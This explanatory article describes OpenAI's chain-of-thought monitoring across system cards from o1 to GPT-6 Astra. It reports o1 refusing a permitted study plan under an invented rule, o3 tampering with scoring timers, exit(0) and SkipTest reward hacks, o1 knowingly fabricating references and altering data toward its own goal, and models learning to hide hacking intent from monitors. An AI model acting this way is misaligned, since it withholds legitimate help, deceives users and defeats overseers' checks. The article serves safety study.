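# How OpenAI monitors the chains of thought of its reasoning models, as reported in its system cards from o1 to GPT-6 Astra

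## What a chain of thought is and what OpenAI's system cards report

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, usually called a chain of thought (CoT), before it gives an answer. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on September 12, 2024. A chain of thought can run from a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) to tens of thousands, and because it is mostly ordinary language, a person or another model can read it. Since o1-preview, OpenAI has used other models to read chains of thought for signs that a reasoning model is deceiving its users or cheating at its tasks. It publishes some of the findings in system cards, the safety reports it issues with new models.

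### How a model learns to write one

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts a problem many times, each time writing a chain of thought and then an answer, and a grader scores the answers. Training then adjusts the model's internal settings so that chains like the ones that led to good answers become more likely. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, reports that the model learns in this way to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and drop an approach that isn't working. On the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model.

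This kind of training grades the model's answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, points out that the chain is not graded directly and changes only so far as it helps to produce a well-graded answer. A model may therefore write things in its chain that training would punish in an answer, such as a plan to cheat. Monitoring depends on this, so OpenAI later advised developers against rewarding or penalising what chains of thought contain.

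### The raw chain, the summary and the answer

The raw chain is everything the model writes before it answers. Users normally don't see it. ChatGPT shows them the answer and a short, model-written summary of the chain. According to OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models*, developers who build on these models pay for the tokens in the raw chain but cannot read them, though they can ask for a summary. In the guide's example, the model is asked for the capital of France. The summary mentions adding a hint of the city's charm, its history and art, and then a preference for keeping things brief. The answer is one sentence naming Paris.

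When OpenAI announced o1, it said it was hiding the raw chain of thought for the sake of user experience, competitive advantage and the ability to monitor the chain. It argued that a chain is only informative if the company does not train it to comply with policy or please users, and it did not want to show the public a chain without that training, which might contain objectionable text. Korbak and colleagues also see a risk to monitoring in showing the chain, because doing so could bring legal and reputational pressure to make it look safe, but they make no recommendation on whether to show it.

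In the o1 system card, OpenAI (2024) reported training the summariser to avoid disallowed content, which is training that the raw chain is supposed to be free of. This training makes sense for text that millions of people read, but it also makes the summary weak evidence of what the chain contained. An outside researcher with ordinary access to OpenAI's main models can see only the summary.

### Why read the text and not the network

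A chain of thought is text, so a monitor can read it directly. The neural network itself does its work in activations, the long lists of numbers that it computes between reading its input and producing its output. Activations in principle hold everything a monitor could want to know, but they are very hard to read. OpenAI described them in 2024 as "large blocks of illegible numbers" from which researchers had extracted only simple concepts. Tools have improved since then. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method for turning activations into text, though it also describes activations as difficult to understand.

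A readable chain of thought is of little use for monitoring if the important reasoning happens elsewhere, but the design of current models makes this less likely. Nearly all of them are transformers, networks in which each token passes through a fixed stack of layers from bottom to top. A result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes it out as a token, which it then reads at the bottom of the stack on its next step. A long sequence of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the written text at some point, and the chain serves as the model's working memory. Korbak and colleagues call this the necessity to think out loud. They distinguish it from a propensity to do so, where a model writes down reasoning it could have done without writing. Monitoring can also benefit from the propensity, but a change in training could remove it.

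The same paper describes gaps even in the argument from necessity. The argument guarantees only that some of the reasoning for a hard task appears in the chain, so an incriminating part could still be missing. The tokens could in theory come to carry meanings that no human reader would recognise. Some harmful actions may also need very little reasoning.

### Faithfulness

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects how the model actually arrived at its answer. But a model can settle on an answer for one reason and then write a plausible derivation based on another. In the o1 system card, OpenAI said that whether chains of thought accurately reflect what goes on in the model was an open research question, and warned that they might not be fully legible and faithful "in the future or even now".

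*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines faithfulness more exactly: the prompt should affect the answer only through the chain. One test is to alter the chain and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the chain may have played no part in producing the answer, even if the two agree perfectly.

Most experiments on the question use planted hints. The researcher gives the model a multiple-choice question with a hint pointing to a wrong option. If the model picks that option, the researcher checks whether the chain mentions the hint. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) ran this test on twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download and whose raw chains anyone can read. The models followed the hint in 10,506 cases. In 55.4% of these, the chain contained words related to the hint but the answer did not; in 32.4% both did, and in 11.8% neither did. One of the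 twelve was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. It followed the hint 819 times, and 93% of those chains contained hint-related words, but none of the answers did.

That result strongly favours reading chains over reading answers, but it is weaker evidence about faithfulness. Young searched for keywords, and a chain could easily contain some of them ("pattern", "source", "consistent") for other reasons. The search would also miss a paraphrase of the hint. Even a real mention of the hint doesn't prove that the hint caused the answer.

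How often models follow a hint without acknowledging it depends a good deal on the hint's difficulty. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) compared simple and complex hints on eleven models, using questions that each model could answer correctly unaided. A simple hint stated the wrong option outright in metadata around the question. A complex hint required a calculation, such as numbering the letters from A = 0, adding X and D (23 + 3 = 26), and taking the remainder after dividing by 4, which is 2 and so points to option C. All eleven models followed simple hints more often than chance would explain, and often without saying so. With complex hints, most models chose the hinted option without acknowledging the hint about as often as they chose it with no hint present. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, showed the widest gap on simple hints.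 It followed them without acknowledgment 38 percentage points more often than it picked the same options with no hint present, compared with 5 points for complex hints.

This fits the argument from necessity and suggests that a chain is most trustworthy on tasks where the model has to write one to succeed. The GPT-5.5 number needs some caution because Dhoot and colleagues do not state whether they read that model's raw chain or the summary that OpenAI provides, which could leave out an acknowledgment that the chain contained. Their design also can't distinguish a model that fails to decode a complex hint from one that decodes it but doesn't use it.

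### What the monitors look for

A CoT monitor is an automated system, usually another language model with written instructions, that reads a chain of thought and flags signs of misbehaviour. It may also read the monitored model's actions and final answer. After a flag, the developer can block the response, replace it or pass it to a person for review.

Much of what OpenAI's monitors look for falls into two categories. One is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training or testing by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The system card for o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025) gives an example from tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR asked o3 to make an operation on a graphics chip run faster. In 5 of 24 runs, the model tampered with the scoring, for instance by overriding the timing functions so that they recorded a tiny running time regardless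 of how fast the operation ran. Across all of METR's tasks, about 1% of o3's attempts involved reward hacking.

The other is deception, which OpenAI defined in the o1 card as knowingly giving a user incorrect information, or leaving out crucial information in a way that could create a false belief. Judging whether the model acted knowingly requires the chain of thought, because a made-up web link looks the same in an answer whether the model produced it by mistake or knowingly. In one o1-preview conversation about brownie recipes, the model wrote in its chain of thought that it could not retrieve real links and should produce plausible ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) instead defines a response as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. The two definitions overlap heavily, but deception rates from the two cards do not measure quite the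 same thing.

Recall and precision measure how well a monitor works. Recall is the share of real cases it catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 responses are deceptive, and a monitor flags 25 responses, 16 of them correctly. Its recall is 16 out of 20, or 80%, and its precision is 16 out of 25, or 64%. Precision also depends on how common the misbehaviour is. If the monitor checked 10,000 responses, of which only 20 were deceptive, and raised false alarms at the same rate, it would flag about 92 honest responses along with 16 deceptive ones, and its precision would drop to about 15%. A precision figure from a test set with many deceptive responses therefore does not apply to ordinary traffic, where deception is rarer.

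### What a system card is

OpenAI writes its own system cards and usually publishes one when it releases a model. A card describes in general terms how the company trained the model, then reports the results of safety tests, such as whether the model refuses harmful requests, how often it invents facts and whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. On *Deployment safety*, the web page that collects the cards, OpenAI says it aims to share how deployed models perform in evaluations, what risks it measures and what it does to improve.

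The system cards are the main public record of OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring, but OpenAI writes them about its own products and chooses which tests to run and which results to publish. The cards also cover work by outside testers such as METR, though the passage on METR's work in the o3 card is labelled as OpenAI's summary of a longer report. Because the raw chains are hidden, readers cannot rerun a monitor on them to check the reported counts.

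Cards also change after publication. OpenAI logged six changes to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in the card's first four weeks, including corrections to scores on a health benchmark that a misconfigured test had got wrong. On April 24, 2026, OpenAI added sections on chain-of-thought monitorability (roughly, how much a monitor can learn from a chain) to the cards for o3 and GPT-5, long after both models had come out. Korbak and colleagues had called for this sort of reporting the year before. The section added to the o3 card mistakenly names GPT-5.2 Thinking as the model under test in a passage about o3's results. The same page is dated March 2024, a year before o3 was released.

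### The models in order

OpenAI's first reasoning model was o1-preview, an early version of o1 released in September 2024. The full o1 followed in December 2024, and o3-mini, a smaller model, in January 2025. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini together in April 2025. These models make up the "o-series", a name OpenAI did not use for later models. GPT-5, released in August 2025, combined a fast model for most questions with a reasoning model for hard ones. OpenAI listed the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, as the successor to o3. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came next, followed by GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI has since released more models and updates, including GPT-6.1 Terra.

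The GPT-6 Astra system card describes reinforcement learning in almost the same words as the o3 card, including the "long internal chain of thought" that the model produces before it responds. By then OpenAI was monitoring all use of Astra inside the company that involved tools, including the model's chains of thought.

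## The first deception monitor, on o1-preview and o1

OpenAI first reported results from a CoT monitor in the system card for o1-preview, published on September 12, 2024. It called the monitor rudimentary and presented it as a case study. OpenAI repeated the test for the full o1 and reported the results in that model's card on December 5.

### How the monitor worked

The monitor was GPT-4o, which OpenAI prompted to look for deception in o1-preview's chain of thought and final output. GPT-4o doesn't write a chain of thought and is weaker than o1-preview, so the test was also a small trial of a weaker model overseeing a stronger one.

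OpenAI first tested the monitor on a small internal set of deceptive and non-deceptive o1-preview responses. The monitor classified 92% of them correctly. OpenAI did not disclose how many responses the set contained, what share were deceptive, or who labeled them.

OpenAI then ran the monitor on o1-preview's responses to about 100,000 synthetic prompts, used in place of real ChatGPT conversations. It didn't explain how it made the prompts. If real users ask for sources or obscure facts more often than the synthetic prompts did, the rate of deception in real use could be higher than the rate in this test. OpenAI reported results from real user traffic only for later models.

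GPT-4o gave a reason for each flag, and OpenAI sorted the reasons into categories, so the counts in both cards depend on GPT-4o's explanations. Neither card mentions people checking all the flagged responses.

### What it flagged

| | o1-preview (September 2024) | o1 (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of thought checked | 102,443 | 102,443 |
| Flagged as deceptive | 811 (0.79%) | 180 (0.17%) |
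| Intentional hallucinations | 389 (0.38%) | 43 (0.04%) |
| Unintentional hallucinations | 183 (0.18%) | no such category |
| Overconfident answers | 18 (0.02%) | no such category |
| Hallucinated policies | no such category | 91 (0.09%) |
| Other | 221 (0.22%) | 46 (0.04%) |

A hallucination is made-up information. OpenAI called a hallucination intentional if the chain of thought contained some evidence that the model knew the information was wrong or invented. Most intentional hallucinations came from requests for articles, websites, books or similar sources, which the models could not look up because they had no internet access. A hallucinated policy is a rule that the model invents and then follows. For example, a model might withhold the answer to a homework question because it thinks OpenAI forbids giving one.

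Many of the September flags were false alarms by OpenAI's own definition of deception, which requires the model to mislead the user knowingly. The 183 unintentional hallucinations don't meet that definition. The 221 "other" cases don't seem to either, since OpenAI attributed them to fairly harmless causes, such as an answer that ran out of space or a reply to an earlier question in the conversation. That leaves 407 responses, or half of those flagged. For o1, the share of flagged responses that count as deception is 24% if only the intentional hallucinations are included and 74% if the hallucinated policies are included too.

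Some press coverage missed these distinctions. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Releases Its Highly Anticipated GPT o1 Model* described the synthetic prompts as 100,000 ChatGPT conversations and the flagged responses as incorrect answers. It also reported that the model knew roughly a third of those answers were wrong, but intentional hallucinations made up 48% of the flagged responses.

Intentional hallucinations fell by a factor of nine from o1-preview to o1, apparently on the same prompts, since both cards give the same total. The reason is unclear. OpenAI measured a 44% hallucination rate for both models on SimpleQA, a test of about 4,000 short factual questions, so o1 had not become much less prone to making things up in general. It may have learned not to invent references in particular, or it may have written less in its chain of thought about what it didn't know, which would lower the count without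 making its answers more honest.

The change of categories makes the comparison even harder, because OpenAI did not say whether the monitor had stopped flagging unintentional hallucinations and overconfident answers or now put them in "other". The December card also still describes the monitor as reading "o1-preview completions", just before it gives the results for o1. This wording is probably left over from September, because the counts and examples are new. But the 92% accuracy figure in the same passage refers to o1-preview's responses, and OpenAI gave no accuracy figure for the monitor on o1.

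There was also some doubt about which version of o1 the card described. Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, complained that OpenAI had run many of its tests on a weaker version than the one it released. On December 19, OpenAI added a note to the web version of the card, saying that it had run the chain-of-thought tests on "o1-dec5-release". It had used an earlier version for its tests of dangerous capabilities, so the complaint was justified for those tests. In the note, OpenAI also mentioned an improved o1, launched on December 17, which the card does not cover.

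### Four flagged conversations

In the conversation about brownies, o1-preview gave the user a recipe with a few references, and the user asked for more. In its chain of thought, the model worked out what the references should look like and reminded itself that it "cannot retrieve actual URLs, so should format plausible ones". It then gave the user twelve references with links and descriptions, none of which existed, according to OpenAI. The user could have found that out by clicking on the links, but wouldn't have learned that the model had already noted it couldn't look links up.

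OpenAI's example of overconfidence was a puzzle in which the user wanted one word that fitted six hints. In its chain of thought, the model chose "magic" as the most likely word, but it also considered "battle" and "hope", and suggested telling the user that the word needed checking. In its answer, the model said that "Magic" fitted every hint and left out its doubts.

In one example from the December card, a user asked o1 for a study plan to go with an application to a Chinese university. In its chain of thought, o1 recalled that universities warn applicants about cheating with AI, classed the request as academic "doping" and concluded that it should not write the plan. It then apologized and refused in one sentence, without indicating that it was following a rule it had made up.

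OpenAI wrote that it didn't consider this refusal deception "per se". The monitor had flagged it because the model intentionally left out important information, which can be a sign of deception. Mowshowitz thought some of the supposedly hallucinated policies, including this one, were reasonable guesses about how to behave ethically. The chain of thought showed OpenAI why the model had refused a request that the company was happy for it to fulfil, which the refusal alone would not have shown.

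The other December example is the best evidence in either card that a model knowingly fabricated something. After a long conversation about detectors, the user asked o1 to cite papers. The web version of the card prints a longer extract from the chain, in which the model noted that policy forbids inventing references and planned to say that it couldn't find any. It then gave four references anyway. The first was a 2018 article in the *Journal of Synchrotron Radiation*, which OpenAI could not find in a quick search. The brownie chain, by contrast, never mentions that inventing links is wrong.

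In all four conversations, the chain of thought contained important information that the answer did not. But OpenAI chose these conversations as illustrations, and it didn't report how GPT-4o performed when it read only the answers, so the cards don't show how much the chains improved detection overall.

### What 92% accuracy means

Accuracy is the share of all the monitor's verdicts that are correct, including its decisions not to flag, while recall is the share of deceptive responses that it flags. Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*, a podcast episode about o1, appears to have confused the two. It estimated that o1 would scheme against hundreds or thousands of users a day even if OpenAI deployed its "92%-accurate" monitor, as if the monitor would miss 8% of cases.

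The figure also cannot mean that the monitor raised false alarms on 8% of honest responses. Nearly all of the 102,443 responses to the synthetic prompts were presumably honest, so that rate would have produced about 8,200 false alarms. The monitor raised only 811 flags in total, correct and incorrect. Its false-alarm rate on those prompts was therefore at most about 0.8%, and for o1 at most about 0.2%.

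So the validation set must have been quite unlike the test prompts. It may have contained harder cases, or a much larger share of deceptive ones. This matters because accuracy depends on the mix:

accuracy = *d* × recall + (1 − *d*) × (1 − *f*)

Here *d* is the share of deceptive responses in the validation set and *f* is the false-alarm rate on honest ones. Assuming *f* was also 0.8% on this set, 92% accuracy implies a recall of about 85% if half the responses were deceptive, 63% if a fifth were, and only 27% if a tenth were. Readers therefore can't judge how good the monitor is from its accuracy without knowing *d*.

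Recall on the synthetic prompts is also unknown. To estimate it, OpenAI would have needed people to read a sample of the unflagged responses, and neither card mentions such a check. Even if reviewers had read 1,000 of them and found no deception, the true rate among all unflagged responses could plausibly have been as high as 0.3%, or about 300 missed cases.

The monitor probably missed some cases in which the model made something up and its chain of thought never acknowledged it. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) tested two open Qwen3 models on puzzles such as whether one person could contact another under a set of rules, with a necessary connection deliberately left out. The models invented facts in their chains of thought and reasoned from them without stating an intention to deceive. When asked a follow-up question, one of them worked out the correct answer but did not mention the fact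 it had invented earlier. These examples don't show how often o1 did the same, but a monitor that looks for signs of awareness in the chain would find little evidence in such cases.

### OpenAI's reading of the results

OpenAI found it encouraging that the monitor had not caught either model deliberately deceiving a user for any reason other than to satisfy the user's request. OpenAI suggested that training could accidentally produce deception aimed at satisfying requests, because a model rewarded for pleasing users might learn to give them agreeable or inaccurate answers.

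The absence of other motives is weak evidence, because the monitor's recall is unknown and ordinary chat prompts may give a model few reasons to have them. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deceptive behaviour, ran tests that did supply such reasons. In one, o1 had to process data while pursuing a goal that conflicted with the user's. OpenAI reported in the December card that o1 appeared to do the work but altered the data to suit its own goal in 19% of cases, and in 6% when Apollo had not told it to pursue the goal strongly. Apollo designed the scenarios to bring out this behaviour, so the rates don't apply to normal use, but they show that o1 could deceive users for reasons other than pleasing them.

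Mowshowitz accepted that OpenAI's finding was good news, but asked what would happen when the instructions of a developer building on the model conflicted with the user's interests. A model that misleads people to satisfy a request might mislead the user to satisfy the developer. He also observed that people often learn to deceive without consciously telling themselves they are about to lie, and suggested that models might too.

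### Deception or confabulation

The brownie links also started an argument about whether "intentional hallucination" was the right name for what the monitor had found. In *OpenAI's Strawberry "Thought Process" Sometimes Shows It Scheming to Trick Users*, Tangermann treated the links as the model knowingly deceiving the user. The alternative is that o1-preview was confabulating, meaning it produced false details without being aware they were false.

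In an online forum discussion of the September card, commenters who saw deception pointed out that the chain of thought contrasted "actual" links with "plausible" ones. They also argued that the model knew what users wanted. When one of them asked o1-preview, it answered that people who ask for references generally expect working links, so by its own account, invented links could hardly satisfy the request.

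The main objection was that a model may have memorised a web address even if it cannot retrieve it. Language models memorise many addresses in training, and the baking site in the first reference is real. "Plausible" could have meant reasonable. On this view, o1-preview was recalling links as well as it could and had no way to check them.

Earlier research partly supports both sides. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 for 1,000 titles of computer science references, and 46.8% were invented. They then asked the model in several separate sessions who wrote each work and compared the answers, expecting them to agree only for real works. Given one real and one invented title at random, this method scored the real one higher about 88% of the time. Asking the model directly whether the work existed did about as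 well.

So GPT-4 usually had the information it needed to tell real references from invented ones. But the method sometimes failed when an invented title closely resembled a real one. For example, GPT-4 made up a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and consistently gave it the same authors as the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. A made-up recipe page on a real baking site is similarly close to a real reference. And even if a model could recognise a false reference when questioned, it may not have done so while writing the answer.

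Part of the disagreement comes from differing definitions of deception. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places deception on a scale from behavioural to strategic. Behavioural deception is a side effect of training. The paper's standard example is a made-up citation, which a model produces because training rewarded text that looked like citations. Strategic deception requires evidence that the model has an objective, represents misleading someone as a way to advance it, and chooses its output for that reason. The same false statement can fit either description. *When Thinking LLMs Lie* (2025) sets a similarly demanding test, in which the model must acknowledge in its chain of thought both the truth and its deliberate choice to depart from it.

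OpenAI's definition is looser, since it requires the model to know the information is wrong but not to have a plan to mislead. The brownie conversation arguably meets this definition, because the model proposes plausible links in its chain of thought in place of ones it could not retrieve. The conversation doesn't meet the strategic definition, because the chain of thought never mentions what the user will believe or why misleading the user would help. The physics conversation comes closer to the strategic definition, but the published extract doesn't show why o1 abandoned its plan to say that it had found nothing. "Knowing fabrication" probably describes both conversations better than "scheming".

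Training that rewarded answers for looking right could have produced this behaviour without any intent to deceive. Some participants in the forum discussion suggested that an automated grader without internet access had scored o1-preview's answers. Such a grader could not have checked links, and if it never saw the chain of thought, it could not have penalised the decision to invent them. OpenAI has not confirmed this account, but its later *Why language models hallucinate* makes a related argument, that most rankings of models reward accuracy and so favour guessing over admitting uncertainty. On SimpleQA, o4-mini declined to answer only 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong, while answering almost as many correctly.

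The same question came up with o3-mini, which sometimes claimed to have completed tasks it could not do. Halstead and Westover argue that its chain of thought often showed that the deception was intentional.

That inference depends on the chain being accurate. If a chain misrepresents what led to an answer, the monitor could label an honest error intentional or miss a deliberate one. In both cards, OpenAI ended its account of the monitor with its warning about legibility and faithfulness. It said it was investigating whether scaling up models like o1 would make these problems better or worse, and how to make future models easier to monitor.

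## The 2025 reward-hacking study and the advice not to train on chains of thought

OpenAI's first monitor read the chains of thought of already trained models, and nothing in either card suggests that its verdicts were used to train them. OpenAI advises against lowering a model's reward whenever the monitor finds it planning to cheat, though this would be an obvious next step. It first argued against training on chains of thought in September 2024, and in March 2025 it published the experiment that is now the main basis for this advice.

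### The advice before the experiment

In the o1 announcement, OpenAI gave this advice as one of its reasons for hiding the raw chain. It wrote that it "cannot train any policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought" if it is to check chains for problems such as manipulation of the user. It gave no experimental evidence for this. It also mentioned only those two kinds of training, so rewarding a chain for being short or for containing valid steps would not obviously break the rule.

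The rule is in tension with another passage in the same announcement, in which OpenAI reports that integrating its policies into the chain of thought was an effective way to teach a model values. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), published that December, explains how this worked for the o-series. OpenAI gave a reasoning model prompts with the text of the relevant safety policies, and collected the chains and answers it wrote. A second model, which also had the policies, filtered these examples. OpenAI then deleted the policy text from the prompts and trained a new model to imitate the remaining examples, including the chains. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, taught the new model to recall the policies from memory and reason about them. In the final stage, reinforcement learning, the second model served as a reward model, scoring the new model's responses.

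According to the full paper by Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, OpenAI hid the chain of thought from the reward model during reinforcement learning to avoid encouraging deceptive chains. BlueDot's explainer on the method, *Deliberative alignment*, gives the same reason, saying that a model penalised for bad thoughts may conceal them and still act badly.

So OpenAI does train its models to comply with policy in their chains of thought, but by imitation rather than reward. The two arguably deserve different treatment. In an imitated example, the chain and the answer come from the same attempt, and the model isn't rewarded for writing one thing and doing another. Under reward, the model tries many combinations of chain and answer, and training strengthens whichever scores best, even if that is a compliant chain followed by an answer that breaks the policy.

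Training a model to imitate chains that discuss policy still affects what a monitor can learn from its reasoning. OpenAI illustrates the method with a user who asks, in a simple cipher, how to take payments for a pornographic website without the police tracing him. In its chain, o1 decodes the message, identifies the attempt to trick it, goes through the policy and decides to refuse. The chain is easy to follow, but because of this training, its mention of policy is weaker evidence of what caused the refusal than it would otherwise be. The training might also help to explain the "hallucinated policies" that the monitor found in o1, since a model that has learned to look for a rule before it answers may sometimes make one up.

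### The coding experiment

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) reported the experiment in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They studied a reasoning model of the same kind as o3-mini while it learned to program by reinforcement learning. The model received code to extend or repair. Unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code does what it should, determined its reward.

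During training, the model found ways to get the reward without doing the work, and two of them worked across many tasks. In one, the model's code called `exit(0)`, a command that ends a program and reports success, before all the tests had run. In the other, the code raised a `SkipTest` exception, which programmers normally use to skip a test that doesn't apply. Both methods exploited flaws in the scoring and spread because training rewarded them.

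The model often wrote its plan down first. Korbak and colleagues give "Let's hack" as an example of what models write in such cases. Baker and colleagues prompted GPT-4o, the model that had monitored o1, to look for reward hacking. GPT-4o caught about 95% of the hacks when it could read the chains, and about 60% when it could see only the model's actions and outputs.

This comparison, which the o1 cards lacked, suggests why a weaker model can oversee a stronger one. It takes much less programming skill to recognise a sentence in which the model proposes to get around the tests than to judge whether an early exit in a large program is a legitimate design choice or a trick. However, the researchers can compute recall only for hacks they already know about, so the figures would leave out any kind of cheating that nobody had noticed.

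Baker and colleagues then reduced the reward for any attempt in which the GPT-4o monitor found signs of hacking. After a small amount of this training, the model hacked less and solved more tasks properly. With more training, it learned to hack without showing the intent in its chain of thought. It still hacked at a substantial rate, and the monitor missed most of the hacking. Baker and colleagues called this obfuscated reward hacking.

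### Why a penalty can teach silence

A toy example shows how the same penalty can help at first and do harm later. Suppose that a model can approach a hard programming task in three ways:

- An honest attempt earns 0.2 on average, because it passes the tests one time in five.
- An open hack, which the model mentions in its chain, earns 1 for passing the tests and loses 1 when the monitor flags it, for a total of 0.
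- An unmentioned hack earns 1, because the monitor finds nothing to flag.

Training makes an approach more common if it earns more than the model's current average, and less common if it earns less. In a simple version of this rule, the share *p* of each approach changes at the rate

*p* × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose the model starts with 40% honest attempts, 59% open hacks and 1% unmentioned hacks. Its average reward is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.09. Honest attempts earn more than that, so they become more common, as do unmentioned hacks. Open hacks decline. The rule then gives these shares as training goes on, in arbitrary units of time:

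| Training time | Honest attempts | Open hacks | Unmentioned hacks | All hacks | Share of hacks the monitor catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 59% | 1% | 60% | 98% |
| 3 | 48% | 39% | 13% | 52% | 75% |
| 6 | 22% | 10% | 68% | 78% | 13% |
| 9 | 3% | 1% | 96% | 97% | 1% |

Honest attempts become more common as long as the average reward is below 0.2. Once unmentioned hacks are more than a quarter as common as open ones, the average exceeds 0.2 and training discourages honest attempts too. A developer who watched only the monitor's flags would see the share of flagged attempts fall from 59% to 1% and might conclude that the penalty had worked.

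These numbers are invented and the real model did not follow them, but they help show which changes would matter. A heavier penalty would not help, because an unmentioned hack never incurs it. Without the penalty, a hack would earn 1 whether or not the model mentioned it. The model would then hack more and more, but training would not discourage it from mentioning its hacks.

Training would favour honesty in a few other cases. If the hack is too complicated to carry out without writing down the plan, the model can't hack without mentioning it, and an honest attempt, which earns 0.2, beats an open hack, which earns 0. Training would also favour honesty if the model never tried an unmentioned hack during training, since training can only strengthen what the model does. The developer could also repair the tests so that hacks earn nothing.

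Another possibility is to penalise hacks that show up in the model's actions. If a monitor catches a share *q* of unmentioned hacks this way, those hacks earn 1 − *q* on average, so an honest attempt earns more only if *q* is above 80%. The action-only monitor in the coding experiment had 60% recall, at which an unmentioned hack would still earn 0.4 on average, twice as much as an honest attempt.

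### What OpenAI recommends, and what it costs

Baker and colleagues concluded that because obfuscation is hard to detect, developers may need to refrain from putting strong optimization pressure directly on chains of thought. They called what developers would give up by refraining a "monitorability tax". The word "strong" leaves room for the small amount of training that had worked well in their experiment, but they gave no general way to tell when a small amount has become too much.

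OpenAI dropped the first qualifier when it applied the advice to its open-weight models that August. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) cites the finding and reports that the company decided against "any direct optimization pressure" on the chains of either model. OpenAI hoped that developers could then build their own monitors and that outside researchers would study the chains. It has since described a standing policy against grading chains while it trains reasoning models, but in 2026 it discovered that it had accidentally broken the policy for several released models.

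The gpt-oss card also helps to clarify what "direct" means. In a different chapter, OpenAI reports that it used deliberative alignment to teach both models to refuse harmful requests. If it used the method as published in 2024, the models learned by imitating chains of thought that discuss OpenAI's policies. That is compatible with the card's statement about direct pressure only if the term covers reward or penalty during reinforcement learning but not supervised training on chains of thought.

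According to the card, chains of thought trained without this kind of pressure may contain made-up content and language that doesn't meet OpenAI's safety standards, so OpenAI tells developers to filter, moderate or summarise them before showing them to users. OpenAI summarises the chains itself in ChatGPT, but leaves this work to developers who build applications on gpt-oss.

The advice has a larger drawback in training. A developer who follows it must not penalise hacks that a monitor detects from the chain of thought, even if the monitor catches nearly all of them. The developer therefore gives up the early improvement that Baker and colleagues observed. It can still use the monitor to find and repair faulty tests, block bad actions after release, or penalise hacks that show up in the code. Each of these takes more work than penalising hacks detected from the chain, and a hack that the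 developer cannot find in the code or remove from the tests still earns full reward.

### Direct and indirect pressure

The concern spread beyond OpenAI in July 2025, when Korbak and colleagues published their position paper. Baker was one of the three senior authors among its 41, and four outside experts endorsed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever. The paper contains no new experiments and relies mostly on Baker and colleagues for the effects of training against chains of thought.

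The 2025 study mainly extends the advice by describing more ways that training can put pressure on chains of thought. Direct supervision includes any training that shapes the reasoning itself, such as penalizing bad intentions or training a model to write shorter chains, use valid steps, keep to a certain style or avoid offensive content. OpenAI's 2024 wording covered only part of this.

Training can affect the chain of thought indirectly even though no grader scores it. Rewarding answers that look good changes the network that writes them, and the same network writes the chains. If human raters see the chain along with the answer, it may affect their ratings, and a reward model trained on those ratings will reproduce the preference.

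The repairs that OpenAI's advice permits can be a third route to the same problem. If a developer uses a monitor to find hacks, fixes the tests that allowed them and trains the model again, the hacks that remain possible are the ones the monitor missed. After many rounds, the developer may have selected for hacking that its monitor can't detect, without penalising any chain. Korbak and colleagues compare this to evolutionary pressure. This selection is slower than the effect of a penalty, but it is difficult to avoid if developers are to make any use of monitoring during development.

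Korbak and colleagues ask developers to consider measurements of monitorability when deciding whether to train or release a model, but they don't ask for a ban on training chains of thought. They leave open which kinds and amounts of pressure are safe. If monitorability falls during training, for instance, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. If supervising the reasoning made a model much better aligned and only slightly harder to monitor, the developer might reasonably accept the loss. They also warn that firm commitments to preserve chains in their current form could rule out better safety methods.

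This is more permissive than OpenAI's own policy. A flat rule has the advantage that a company's staff can check whether they have followed it. Weighing a gain in alignment against a loss in monitorability requires good measurements of both, but in July 2025 there was no standard way to measure monitorability, and a model that has learned to hide its intentions may look better aligned than it is.

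### Graded answers and imitated chains

Researchers soon tested whether penalising what a model writes in its answers also changes its chain of thought. *Optimizing the Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, an early research note, reports experiments in simple environments where the model was penalised for mentioning in its answer that it had used a particular cheat. The model stopped mentioning the cheat in both its answer and its chain of thought, although no grader had read the chain. In some experiments, the model left out reasoning that was useful for the task.

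*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a follow-up by the same group, describes two mechanisms. First, a model that learns to write safe-looking answers may generalise and write safe-looking text everywhere. Second, a model writes its chain before its answer, and the chain influences the answer. If safe-looking chains more often lead to answers that score well, training will strengthen those chains along with the answers. This second mechanism would affect even a model that kept its habits for chains and answers separate.

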